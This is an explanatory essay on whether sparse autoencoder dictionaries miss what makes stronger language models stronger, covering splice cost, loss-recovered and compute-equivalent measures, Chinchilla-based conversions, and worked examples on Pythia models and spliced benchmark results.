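# Whether sparse dictionaries miss what makes stronger language models stronger

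## What a dictionary leaves out, and the claim to be tested

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a simple neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a short list of features. Many of these are things a person can recognise, such as a language, a place, a legal term or a closing bracket. Interpretability researchers, who study how a network's internal workings produce its outputs, train dictionaries because the raw state is close to unreadable. In practice, the rewriting always loses something. When researchers replace the original state with the rewritten one, the model's predictions get worse, and can become as bad as those of a model trained far less. This raises the suspicion that a dictionary may capture what weaker models can also do and miss what the stronger model adds. Whether it does matters to anyone who hopes to check a powerful model for dangerous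 abilities or intentions by reading its features.

### From activations to features

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long vector of numbers. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of the residual stream, which is this vector as it passes from layer to layer. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation, written x here.

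A single number in an activation rarely represents just one thing. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, started from a possible explanation called superposition. Under this hypothesis, a model has more features to represent than it has dimensions (the small research model Pythia-70M has only 512), so it gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap. Overlapping directions interfere with one another, and the scheme works only because few features are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, every activation is roughly the sum of a few directions from a very long list, and a second network might be able to learn that list.

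An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix with one row per entry, b and c are offsets that the network learns, and σ is a rule that sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions whose strengths are still above zero:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each entry in the dictionary, called a latent or feature, is a direction dᵢ in activation space with a strength zᵢ on each token. A dictionary can be very large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4.

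Designs differ mainly in σ. Cunningham and colleagues used a ReLU, which turns negative strengths into zeros, and trained the network to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty pulls all the strengths towards zero, including the ones that were right. Their rule, TopK, keeps the k largest strengths, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. JumpReLU, another common choice, gives each latent its own threshold and keeps only strengths above it. The number of latents active on a token is called L0, or k for a TopK dictionary. Llama Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, uses 50 active latents per token.

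However long the training, x̂ differs from x. The difference is the unexplained residual:

e = x − x̂, and therefore x = x̂ + e

The residual stream is the whole vector, while the unexplained residual is only the part of it that the dictionary fails to rebuild. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the unexplained residual itself. Researchers usually measure its size by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared size of the unexplained residual divided by the variance of the activations. A perfect dictionary has an FVU of 0, and one that always returned the average activation would have an FVU of 1.

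### Putting the reconstruction back

FVU treats all directions in activation space alike, but a small error in a direction that later layers rely on can do more harm than a large error elsewhere. So researchers also test how the error affects the model's predictions, using a method called splicing. They run the model on a text up to the dictionary's layer, replace x with x̂ on every token, and then run the remaining layers.

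The measure is cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability is one half and 1.39 nats if it is one quarter. The splice cost is the average rise in this loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

Very different kinds of damage can produce the same average increase in loss. If splicing a dictionary's reconstruction into the model raises the loss by an average of 0.05 nats, the right token may have lost about 5% of its probability everywhere. Or 99 predictions in 100 may be unchanged while the hundredth gets worse by 5 nats, which makes the right token about 150 times less likely. Much of the argument over what dictionaries miss depends on which of these is closer to the truth.

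### The 98% claim

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong, contains an early and unusually concrete statement of the suspicion. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued the sceptical side against Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong moderated.

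Researchers often score an explanation by how much of the loss it recovers, relative to a baseline that replaces a component's output with its average value. Shlegeris objected that on this scale GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4, so an explanation could score very highly and still leave out "the parts of your model that are actually smart".

Greenblatt then wrote that with less than 98% of performance explained, "you degrade from GPT4 perf to GPT3.5 perf". The 98% is for web text and is relative to a unigram or bigram model, which predicts the next token from overall token frequencies or from the one preceding token. Greenblatt immediately added that this was a ballpark figure and that he should double-check his numbers. A comment by the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy quotes the sentence with its baseline but without that caveat, which makes the figure seem firmer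 than it was.

Written out, the quantity Greenblatt had in mind is:

share explained = (baseline loss − loss under the explanation) / (baseline loss − GPT-4's loss)

His claim is then that GPT-3.5 covers about 98% of the distance from a bigram table to GPT-4. That percentage depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, a bigram model has a loss of 6.00 nats, the stronger model 2.00 and the weaker one 2.08, so the weaker model covers 98% of the distance. If the baseline is instead a model with the activation deleted, and its loss is 12 nats, the same weaker model covers 99.2%. The 98% threshold therefore doesn't carry over to scores with a different baseline, and scores for dictionaries often have one.

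Nanda asked whether it would be better to measure what share of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2 an explanation accounts for. Shlegeris answered, correctly, that this only rescales the same measurement. The change moves the zero point, which makes the result easier to read, because a score of zero then means the explanation does no better than the weaker model.

Greenblatt also meant a human-understandable explanation of an entire language model, which is more demanding than a spliced dictionary. A dictionary spliced in at one layer leaves all the other layers running as before, and it gets credit for every latent, including those nobody has managed to interpret. A dictionary that falls below 98% has therefore failed an easier test than Greenblatt's, and reaching 98% would not be enough to meet his standard.

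Greenblatt worried that an explanation covering 90% of performance might cover only things that never posed a safety concern. He allowed that it might well include a good deal that is specific to GPT-4, but "we can't know that" from this metric. Nanda called the point compelling, although he doubted that GPT-4's advantage lies in being slightly better everywhere. Later in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt turned to the hope that auditors could use dictionaries to rule out bad behaviour without understanding most of the model. He saw no particular reason to think this more likely than that much of the interesting material lies in what the dictionary leaves out.

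### Rare features as dark matter

Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, suggested what that material might be in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a bulletin that the team asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The team had trained a dictionary that found 13 million features in a version of its model Claude, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets cross there. Olah reckoned that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found, each correspondingly rarer in text. Claude also has information about Olah himself, but the dictionary was a long way from containing a feature for him. More speculatively,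 he suggested that there may be features for memorised passages, which could be numerous and extremely rare.

Olah compared such features to dark matter. They may be the vast majority of the network's features, but they go unseen because they are rare. The comparison fits earlier work, cited by Engels and colleagues, which found that whether dictionaries learned features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods depended predictably on how often each occurred. Olah suspected that resolving a feature may be effectively impossible below some frequency.

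Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" differently, for all the variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained, whether it comes from rare features or something else. Olah's meaning is narrower and is a hypothesis about what the dictionary leaves out.

Olah's estimate is a rough count from one city, and it compares a model with its dictionary, so it doesn't show how stronger models differ from weaker ones. To suspect that dictionaries miss what makes stronger models stronger, we must also assume that what a model gains from extra training is rare knowledge. This is plausible for facts, since a larger model has room for more obscure ones, but it is less obvious for skills. Writing a correct program or keeping track of a long argument may depend on unusual combinations of common features, and a dictionary could contain all of those features. Olah himself remarks that rare features matter less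 because they seldom come up.

### Three versions of the suspicion

People who say that dictionaries miss what makes strong models strong may be making any of three separate claims. The accounting claim is that a dictionary does heavy damage to the model's abilities, the location claim is that the damage falls mainly on the most advanced ones, and the permanence claim is that better dictionaries would not remove it. A dictionary could do heavy damage spread evenly across everything the model does, or slight damage only to its most advanced abilities, and a better dictionary might remove either kind.

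The accounting claim is about totals. It holds that the dictionary explains no more loss than a weaker model achieves, or in other words that the spliced stronger model predicts text no better than the weaker one. To test it, researchers measure three losses on the same text and compute the surviving share of the gap:

surviving share = (weaker model's loss − spliced stronger model's loss) / (weaker model's loss − stronger model's loss)

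A result of zero or below counts for the claim, and a result clearly above zero counts against it for that pair of models and that dictionary. This is Nanda's proposed measure with the choice of weaker model left open. That choice has to be explicit because loss rises smoothly as models get weaker, so if splicing in a dictionary raises a model's loss at all, some weaker model will have the same loss. Saying that the spliced model is as bad as "a weaker model" is therefore uninformative without saying how much weaker. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues put the equivalent at a model with 10% of the pretraining compute.

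The location claim is that the abilities the stronger model adds depend on the unexplained residual more than its other abilities do. This differs from the trivial truth that the whole splice cost comes from removing the unexplained residual, which holds for any dictionary and any model, however the abilities are arranged inside. Since x = x̂ + e, adding the residual back restores the original activation, and with it every prediction the model makes. Researchers rely on this in their tools. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from Anthropic, describes a "replacement model" in which interpretable components stand in for parts of the original, and Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains the local variant, which corrects each reconstruction by its error so that the outputs match the original model's.

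The lost abilities were not necessarily in the unexplained residual, because the later layers are nonlinear and act on the reconstruction and the residual together. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where the dictionary reconstructs the signal a and misses the signal b. When both signals are 1, the neuron outputs 1. Splicing removes b, so the output drops to 0 and the ability is lost. Removing a and keeping b would also give 0. The ability needs both signals, so an experimenter who deletes only one will credit that one with the whole ability. Nanda also raised the possibility that some of the damage comes from feeding the later layers an activation unlike any that occurred in training.

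So evidence on location has to come from comparing abilities. The test uses one set of tasks on which the stronger model clearly beats the weaker one and another on which they do equally well, and measures what share of its performance the stronger model loses on each when the dictionary is spliced in. A larger share lost on the first set supports the location claim, provided that random noise raising the average loss by the same amount doesn't produce the same pattern, since difficult tasks may be fragile under any disturbance. Losing similar shares on both sets counts against the claim, and so does a spliced model that still solves problems the weaker model gets wrong. Greenblatt gave an example of the latter using interview-level programming problems, of which he roughly estimated that GPT-4 solved 50% and GPT-3.5 solved 20%. An explanation of GPT-4 that still solved 40%, preserving two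 thirds of the gap, would have impressed him, but he expected this to be very hard to achieve.

The permanence claim is that larger or better dictionaries will not change any of this. It has to be limited to dictionaries that stay sparse and whose latents a person can still interpret, because perfect reconstruction is possible without those limits. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the dimension of the activation, and that an infinitely long dictionary could reconstruct everything with a single active latent but would have no interesting structure. It would count for permanence if the performance lost when such dictionaries' reconstructions are spliced into the model levelled off well above zero as the dictionaries grew, across several designs. It would count against permanence if that loss kept falling, or if a new design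 brought it below the level where earlier designs had stalled.

The evidence in 2024 leaned somewhat towards a floor. When Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, the fit was much better with a term that does not shrink as latents are added. By the constants they report, that term is about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and about 18% with 128. They also found that, at a fixed number of active latents, splice cost follows reconstruction error along a smooth curve, so if the error has a floor, the splice cost probably has one too. They had not expected the non-shrinking term, and suggested that it might reflect unstructured noise in the activations. Missing such noise would be harmless if the later layers don't use it.

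Two commenters on the 2023 dialogue had already disagreed about this. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, guessed that the shortfall from 99% reflects real messiness inside the models and would remain even with better methods. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, expected the opposite and called current methods "pretty primitive". Olah wrote that dictionary learning would have to become orders of magnitude more efficient to reach the rarest features, which did not seem totally impossible to him but was very uncertain. A curve fitted to one family of dictionaries cannot settle the question, because it does not show how untried designs would perform.

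## Measuring how far a dictionary sets a model back

The accounting claim is the easiest of the three to test, because the test needs only average losses. A researcher picks a layer and a text, measures how much the loss rises when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the layer's activations, and converts that increase into a unit for comparing models. The replacement is routine, although several choices in it can change the result. Most of the disagreement is over the conversion, since the same increase can look negligible in one unit and severe in another.

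### Recording the splice cost

Gao and colleagues spliced a dictionary into GPT-4 five sixths of the way through the network, reasoning that a layer near the end should contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used the middle layer of each public model they studied. Some dictionaries rebuild only the output of one attention or MLP block (the two kinds of component in a layer) instead of the whole residual stream. Splicing in one of these usually harms the model much less, because it leaves everything already in the residual stream unchanged, so measurements from the two kinds of splice aren't comparable. Following a computation from features in one layer to features in another requires splicing several layers at once, and the damage may build up, so a measurement at one layer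 could understate the harm.

The measurement should use text that the dictionary wasn't trained on and that resembles the text the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Passage length also matters. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, and Delisle and Tan cut theirs at 128. Passages this short can't test skills that depend on an earlier page, so these measurements leave out the dictionary's effect on those skills. If stronger models are better partly because they handle long documents well, the measurements will miss that part of their advantage.

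Average loss can also hide changes that cancel out, because a splice improves some predictions by luck while making others worse. Gao and colleagues therefore also record the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the spliced model's probabilities for all possible next tokens differ from the original model's. It is zero only if the probabilities are identical. The comparison with weaker models, however, uses the loss.

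### Why loss recovered flatters

Many papers report the splice cost as loss recovered, which compares it with the damage from deleting the activation altogether:

loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − original loss) / (loss with the activation deleted − original loss)

Suppose the original model has a loss of 2 nats, the spliced model 3, and the model with the activation deleted 13. Splicing adds 1 nat to the loss and deletion adds 11, so loss recovered is 1 − 1/11, or 91%. The rise from 2 nats to 3 is a very large setback for a language model, even though 91% sounds like a good reconstruction. It means that the right token loses almost two thirds of its probability on a typical prediction.

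The score is high because the baseline is so poor. Setting the whole residual stream to zero halfway through a model erases everything the model has computed about the text up to that point. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so a model at 13 nats does worse than uniform guessing. Almost any dictionary will do far better than that. Replacing the activation with its average does less damage and so gives a lower score, but the average still contains no information about the particular text.

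Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens and reported a loss recovered of 98.2%. They also reported a compute-equivalent of 10%, meaning that an ordinary model trained with 10% of the original training compute would have the same loss as the spliced model. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the work, listed this setback among the limitations.

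The 10% figure describes one dictionary at one layer of a long-surpassed model, and it doesn't apply to today's models or dictionaries. But it does show how much the two scores can differ for the same dictionary.

After that result, one interpretability researcher guessed that most other dictionaries would have a compute-equivalent of between 1% and 10%, or even less, and that 50% would be surprising for any model that wasn't tiny. Most papers did not report their results in a form that was easy to convert, and the researcher allowed that some dictionary might do much better.

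### Converting nats into compute

To turn a splice cost into a compute-equivalent, we need to know how loss falls as training compute grows. The usual starting point is the work of Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), and fitted a formula to the final losses:

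L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from the model's limited size and limited training.

Training compute C is roughly 6ND, so a fixed budget can pay for a large model trained briefly or a small one trained for longer. To find the best split, we substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) writes out the algebra. At the optimum,

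αA/N^α = βB/D^β

so the two extra terms stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows. N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), and when we put these back into the formula, both terms shrink at the same rate:

L(C) = E + K·C^(−a), with a = αβ/(α+β)

Here K is a constant. (Hoffmann and colleagues use the letter a for a different exponent, the one that governs the size of the model.) Writing this equation once for the original model and once for an ordinary model with the spliced loss, and dividing one by the other, removes K:

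compute-equivalent = ((L_spliced − E) / (L_original − E))^(−1/a)

The formula uses only the loss above the floor E. Its exponent, −1/a, is about −6.5 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, so a modest change in the ratio produces a large change in compute.

Suppose splicing raises a model's loss from 1.93 to 2.036 nats. The starting value is close to what the formula gives for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their predictions. They report E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes a about 0.154. The loss above the floor rises from 0.240 to 0.346, a ratio of 1.44, so the compute-equivalent is about 9%. The increase of 0.106 nats has cancelled the benefit of more than nine tenths of the training compute. If deleting the activation raised the loss by 11 nats, loss recovered would still be 99%.

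For this model to keep at least half of its compute, splicing in the dictionary must raise its loss by less than about 0.027 nats, which is a loss recovered of more than 99.7% on the same scale. The earlier example, where splicing raises the loss from 2 to 3 nats, keeps less than 0.01% of the original compute, despite a loss recovered of 91%.

### How far to trust the conversion

The constants are in dispute. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the same formula to 240 of the original data points, which they recovered from a published figure. They got E = 1.8172, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, so a is about 0.178. With these constants, the rise from 1.93 to 2.036 gives a compute-equivalent of about 2% instead of 9%.

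Most of the difference comes from the floor, E. In the example, changing only E lowers the answer from 9% to about 1%, while changing only the exponent raises it to about 13%. Raising the floor by 0.13 nats more than halves the gap between it and the original model's loss, so the same increase in loss from the splice takes up much more of that gap. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for E. Shifting their E by one standard error either way, with the exponents held fixed, gives answers from 1% to more than 4%.

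The refit is more likely to be right. The original fitting procedure stopped too early, as its authors have confirmed, and the published constants were rounded enough to distort predictions. The refitted formula also recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original constants recommend about 70. But Besiroglu and colleagues had to read the losses off a colour scale, accurate only to about 0.01 nats. So for a model this close to the floor, the conversion can show that a dictionary's compute-equivalent is a few percent, but is too imprecise to distinguish 2% from 4%.

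The floor also depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the formula to C4, a different collection of web text, and gets a floor of about 1.87 nats. Putting that floor and the paper's exponent into the example would give 0.3%. The losses in the example don't come from C4, so this isn't a valid third estimate, but it shows how badly the conversion can go wrong when the constants and losses come from different texts.

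The formula is also harder to apply to the strongest models, because it was fitted to much smaller training runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula predicts the loss of larger runs from smaller ones, and found that its errors grew as the gap in compute widened. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed a curve in the relationship that their formula doesn't capture.

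Even with perfect constants, the same increase in loss lowers the compute-equivalent more for a strong model than for a weak one. Splicing in a dictionary that raises the loss by 0.106 nats leaves the model in the example with 9% of its compute by the original constants. The same increase would leave a weaker model, with a loss of 3.00, with about 60%. This is reasonable for measuring how much training has been wasted, since the last few hundredths of a nat take the most compute to gain. But compute-equivalents will fall as models improve even if splicing raises the loss by exactly the same amount, and someone who sees only the falling percentages could conclude that dictionaries are getting worse at rebuilding activations.

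Interpretability researchers disagree about whether the measure is worth the trouble. It can't be calculated from the dictionary and its model alone, because it also requires a reliable scaling curve or a set of smaller models, and it doesn't carry over from one part of a network to another. Defenders reply that small models take little compute to train compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. They add that every measure based on reconstruction has trouble with comparisons between parts of a network, since those parts contain different information. The defenders are right where a family of models exists, because its smaller members supply the comparison directly, with no need to estimate a floor. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, for example, had access to a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Outsiders studying a company's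 model usually lack such a series and have to borrow a formula for the scaling curve.

### A worked example on public models

Anyone can try the direct comparison with the Pythia models. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, built for research into how models change with size. They all use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so their losses per token are comparable. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size.

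Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on several of these models while studying why important features often fail to reappear when the same dictionary is retrained. They published each model's original loss and splice cost on passages from Wikipedia. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures and from Biderman and colleagues' parameter counts, excluding the parameters that only convert tokens to vectors and back.

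| Model | Original loss | Splice cost | Spliced loss | Share of Pythia-6.9B's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 4.112 | 1.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 3.298 | 19% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 3.205 | 100% |

Splicing the dictionary into Pythia-6.9B raises its average loss from 2.967 to 3.205 nats, slightly worse than Pythia-1.4B without a dictionary. The matched weaker model, meaning the ordinary model with the same average loss, is therefore a little smaller than Pythia-1.4B, and the compute-equivalent is a little under a fifth of Pythia-6.9B's training compute.

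That assumes the weaker model also trains on 300 billion tokens. For a model of 1.4 billion parameters, this is more than 200 tokens per parameter, much more than is efficient, so a model with a better balance of parameters and tokens could reach the same loss with less compute. Correcting for this with the refitted constants lowers the compute-equivalent to about 13%. The correction is rough because those constants come from other data, but it shows that we need to define "an ordinary model" before comparing compute-equivalents.

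Applying the conversion formula directly to the two losses would have given 33% with the original constants and 35% with the refitted ones. These results are close because both losses are far above either floor. Both are well above the 19% that corresponds to a real model. The formula describes other models on other text, and short Wikipedia passages are harder to predict than its floor implies.

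The setback is much smaller for Pythia-1.4B. Its loss rises to 3.298, well below Pythia-160M's 3.953, so its matched weaker model lies between Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B. A straight line between those two models, with loss plotted against the logarithm of compute, gives a compute-equivalent of 69%. Extending the flatter line between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B down to lower compute gives 44%. Loss normally falls more and more slowly along this logarithmic scale, so the true value should lie between these two estimates.

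The results for both models exceed the guessed range of 1% to 10%, even with small dictionaries. However, the guess excluded models so weak that they have little performance to lose, which by current standards may include the whole Pythia family.

### Which weaker model to compare with

The surviving share of the gap compares the spliced model with a weaker model chosen in advance. Since the spliced loss is the original loss plus the splice cost, the definition simplifies to:

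surviving share = 1 − splice cost / (weaker model's loss − stronger model's loss)

The dictionary affects only the numerator, while the choice of weaker model sets the denominator.

Splicing the dictionary into Pythia-6.9B raises its loss by 0.238 nats. Pythia-1.4B is only 0.223 nats behind the larger model, so the surviving share is about −7%, and the dictionary removes all of the larger model's average advantage. Pythia-160M is 0.986 nats behind, so the surviving share is 76%. With the same dictionary, the accounting claim therefore holds when the smaller model is Pythia-1.4B but clearly fails when it is Pythia-160M.

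To test whether a dictionary preserves what a new model adds to its predecessor, researchers should compare the spliced model with that predecessor, and should choose this comparison before seeing the results. This test is demanding because successive models may have similar losses. To preserve half of the gap between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, a dictionary would have to raise the loss by less than 0.112 nats when spliced in, which is less than half the increase this one causes. A very weak model is easy to beat, and beating it is little evidence that the dictionary preserves the newest abilities. Reporting the matched weaker model also helps, since finding it requires choosing only a model family.

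The −7% is also fragile. The spliced Pythia-6.9B's loss is only 0.015 nats higher than Pythia-1.4B's, measured on 256 passages with about 17,600 predictions, and the splice cost comes from a single training run of the dictionary. Delisle and Tan also trained a variant, on the same model and layer, in which the single dominant direction of the activations bypasses the dictionary unchanged. This lowers the splice cost to 0.213 nats and the spliced loss to 3.180, slightly below Pythia-1.4B's, so the surviving share changes from −7% to about +5%.

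These dictionaries are also small. Each has four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, with 64 active on each token. The one for Pythia-6.9B has 16,384 latents and was trained on 5 million tokens of text. The GPT-4 dictionary had about a thousand times as many latents and 8,000 times as much training text. Pythia-6.9B also isn't typical of models its size. Using the same recipe, Delisle and Tan found that splicing in the dictionary raised the loss by between 0.08 and 0.12 nats on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, although differences in tokenizers make the comparison inexact. A larger dictionary, trained for longer, might well put Pythia-6.9B clearly ahead of Pythia-1.4B again.

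## Checking whether the spliced model resembles the weaker one

With a dictionary spliced in, Pythia-6.9B predicts Wikipedia text about as well, on average, as the much smaller Pythia-1.4B. But the two models may be doing well on different tokens, so a similar average doesn't mean they can do the same things.

Suppose that 90% of the tokens in a text are common ones, which most models predict fairly well, and 10% are hard ones, where extra training helps most. All the numbers in this table are invented:

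| | Loss on common tokens | Loss on hard tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 1.70 | 4.00 | 1.930 |
| Weaker model | 1.74 | 4.70 | 2.036 |
| Stronger model after a splice that removes its advantage | 1.74 | 4.70 | 2.036 |
| Stronger model after a splice that does even damage | 1.806 | 4.106 | 2.036 |

As in the earlier compute example, both splices raise the average loss from 1.93 to 2.036 nats, which cancels more than nine tenths of the training compute. They therefore have the same compute-equivalent, and the surviving share of the gap is zero for both. But on the hard tokens, the model with even damage keeps (4.70 − 4.106) / (4.70 − 4.00), or 85%, of the stronger model's advantage. It gives the right token a typical probability of 1.6%, compared with 1.8% for the intact model and 0.9% for the weaker one. On the common tokens it is now worse than the weaker model,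 which offsets this advantage in the average.

The location claim holds that the abilities a stronger model adds depend most on the unexplained residual. Only the splice that removes the stronger model's advantage supports this claim. The damage from splicing could even fall entirely on the common tokens. A spliced model with a loss of about 1.818 on common tokens and 4.00 on hard tokens could have the same weighted average of 2.036 and still keep its whole advantage on the hard tokens.

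### How to run the comparison

To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a weaker model whose loss is close to the spliced model's, ideally from the same family, with the same tokenizer and training text. Pythia-1.4B is a close match for Pythia-6.9B when either of the two dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained is spliced in. One dictionary leaves the larger model's loss just above that of Pythia-1.4B, and the other leaves it just below. If no model in the family is close enough, the researcher can change the number of active latents until the spliced model's loss equals that of an existing smaller model.

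The next step is to compare losses token by token. For each token t, we calculate how far the weaker model and the spliced model fall behind the intact stronger one:

wₜ = weaker model's loss − stronger model's loss

sₜ = spliced model's loss − stronger model's loss

Because of the matching, w and s have the same average. If the spliced model has fallen back to the weaker model's abilities, w and s should also rise and fall together, with splicing doing the most harm on the tokens where the weaker model does worst.

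Some of that agreement will appear whatever the dictionary misses. Both differences subtract the stronger model's loss, so both tend to be large on any token where that loss happened to be low. A correlation above zero therefore proves little by itself. A useful control is to add random noise to the same activations in the stronger model, scaled so that the average loss rises by the same amount. The noisy model will show the same spurious agreement, because its difference also subtracts the stronger model's loss. The correlation for the spliced model supports the location claim only if it is clearly higher than the correlation for the noisy model.

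Two ordinary models of the same size, trained from different random starting points, will disagree about many tokens. The correlation between their shortfalls is therefore a realistic ceiling on the correlation between the spliced model's shortfalls and a weaker model's. A spliced model that came close to this ceiling would resemble a weaker model about as much as two weaker models resemble each other.

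Measurements on single tokens are noisy, though. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, tracked how much splicing raises the loss at different token positions. The measurements varied so much that any effect of position was hard to establish, apart from signs of a slightly smaller increase on the first few tokens. Grouping tokens reduces the noise, but the groups have to be large. If one token in ten is hard, as in the invented example, Delisle and Tan's 17,600 predictions would include only about 1,760 hard ones.

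The way researchers choose the hard tokens can also bias the result. If they pick tokens on which the weaker model did much worse than the stronger one, they will include some where the weaker model did worse only by chance. Almost any other model will do better on those, including the spliced one, so the dictionary will seem to preserve more of the stronger model's advantage than it does. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the tokens before looking at the spliced model's results, either by kind of token or by using a separate pair of models.

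Task scores complete the comparison, since low loss on a hard token doesn't guarantee that a model can solve a problem. The surviving share carries over directly, with scores in place of losses:

surviving share on a task = (spliced score − weaker score) / (stronger score − weaker score)

The test needs tasks on which the stronger model has a clear lead, or the denominator will be too small for a meaningful result. On 1,000 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a lead of 30 points is large enough to work with but a lead of 3 points is not. Comparing answers question by question gives more information, because a spliced model might match the weaker one's score while solving different problems. Two ordinary weaker models would also differ in this way, so this comparison also needs them as a reference.

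The noisy model should be tested on the same tasks to show which abilities are fragile under any disturbance. This fragility would still matter to anyone who wants to run the model on reconstructions, but it would not be evidence that the advanced abilities lie outside the features.

No one appears to have published results from this whole test, on the Pythia pair or any other. Several researchers have done parts of it, mostly by testing a spliced model on benchmark questions without comparing it to a matched weaker model.

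### Benchmark scores of spliced models

Anders (2024) made an early attempt in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, arguing that researchers should use established benchmarks to find which tasks a reconstruction damages. He took a public set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, one for each layer of the residual stream, and spliced them in one at a time. He tested the results mainly on web text from OpenWebText and on 1,000 questions from Lambada, in which a model reads a short passage and must supply its last word. Without a dictionary, GPT-2 small got 26.6% of the Lambada questions right. Splicing at early layers lowered this score only a little, while splicing at late layers lowered it appreciably.

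Average loss was only a rough guide to these scores. Dictionaries at two of the last layers produced about the same loss on Lambada, but the model answered fewer questions correctly with one than with the other. The gap could partly be chance, since the standard error with 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points. Results on individual questions are better evidence. Anders sorted the questions into four groups by whether the intact model and the spliced model each answered correctly. The rise in loss had roughly the same distribution in all four groups, so it was a poor predictor of whether splicing had made the model get a question wrong. The spliced model also got some questions right that the intact model got wrong. In a few of these, splicing lowered the probability of the right word, but lowered the probability of the intact model's wrong answer even more.

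The dictionaries failed differently on passages longer than the 128 tokens they were trained on. They did well up to that length, but beyond it the increase in loss from splicing them in grew steeply, especially at early layers. Anders also tried 1,000 questions from the Children's Book Test, in which a model reads twenty sentences of a story and fills in a missing noun in the next. GPT-2 small scored 41.9% when intact and about 0% with some of the early-layer dictionaries, while the late-layer ones preserved about two thirds of the original score.

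An ordinary weaker model does not fail abruptly at 128 tokens, so the spliced GPT-2 small did not resemble one on long passages. The failure comes from how those dictionaries were trained, and training on longer passages might remove it. A researcher running the matched-model test therefore has to keep the tasks within the length the dictionary was trained on. Otherwise a mismatch in length could look like the loss of an advanced ability. Anders could not have compared the spliced model with a smaller one from the same family anyway, because GPT-2 small is the smallest.

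*Line of Sight* (2025) reports a more extreme mismatch in a vision-language model, which turns pictures into tokens and processes them together with text. The dictionaries' loss-recovered scores were fairly competitive with those of dictionaries for text-only models. When the researchers spliced the dictionaries in only at the image tokens, the model's accuracy on questions about pictures fell slightly. When they spliced them in at every token, accuracy dropped almost to chance and the model no longer gave coherent answers. They attributed this to the training text, which was mainly picture captions with simple instructions, whereas the benchmarks used more complex multiple-choice questions. A weaker model would normally still give a coherent answer, even if it was wrong, so again the damage doesn't look like a return to an earlier stage of training. The good average-loss score also did not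 predict this damage.

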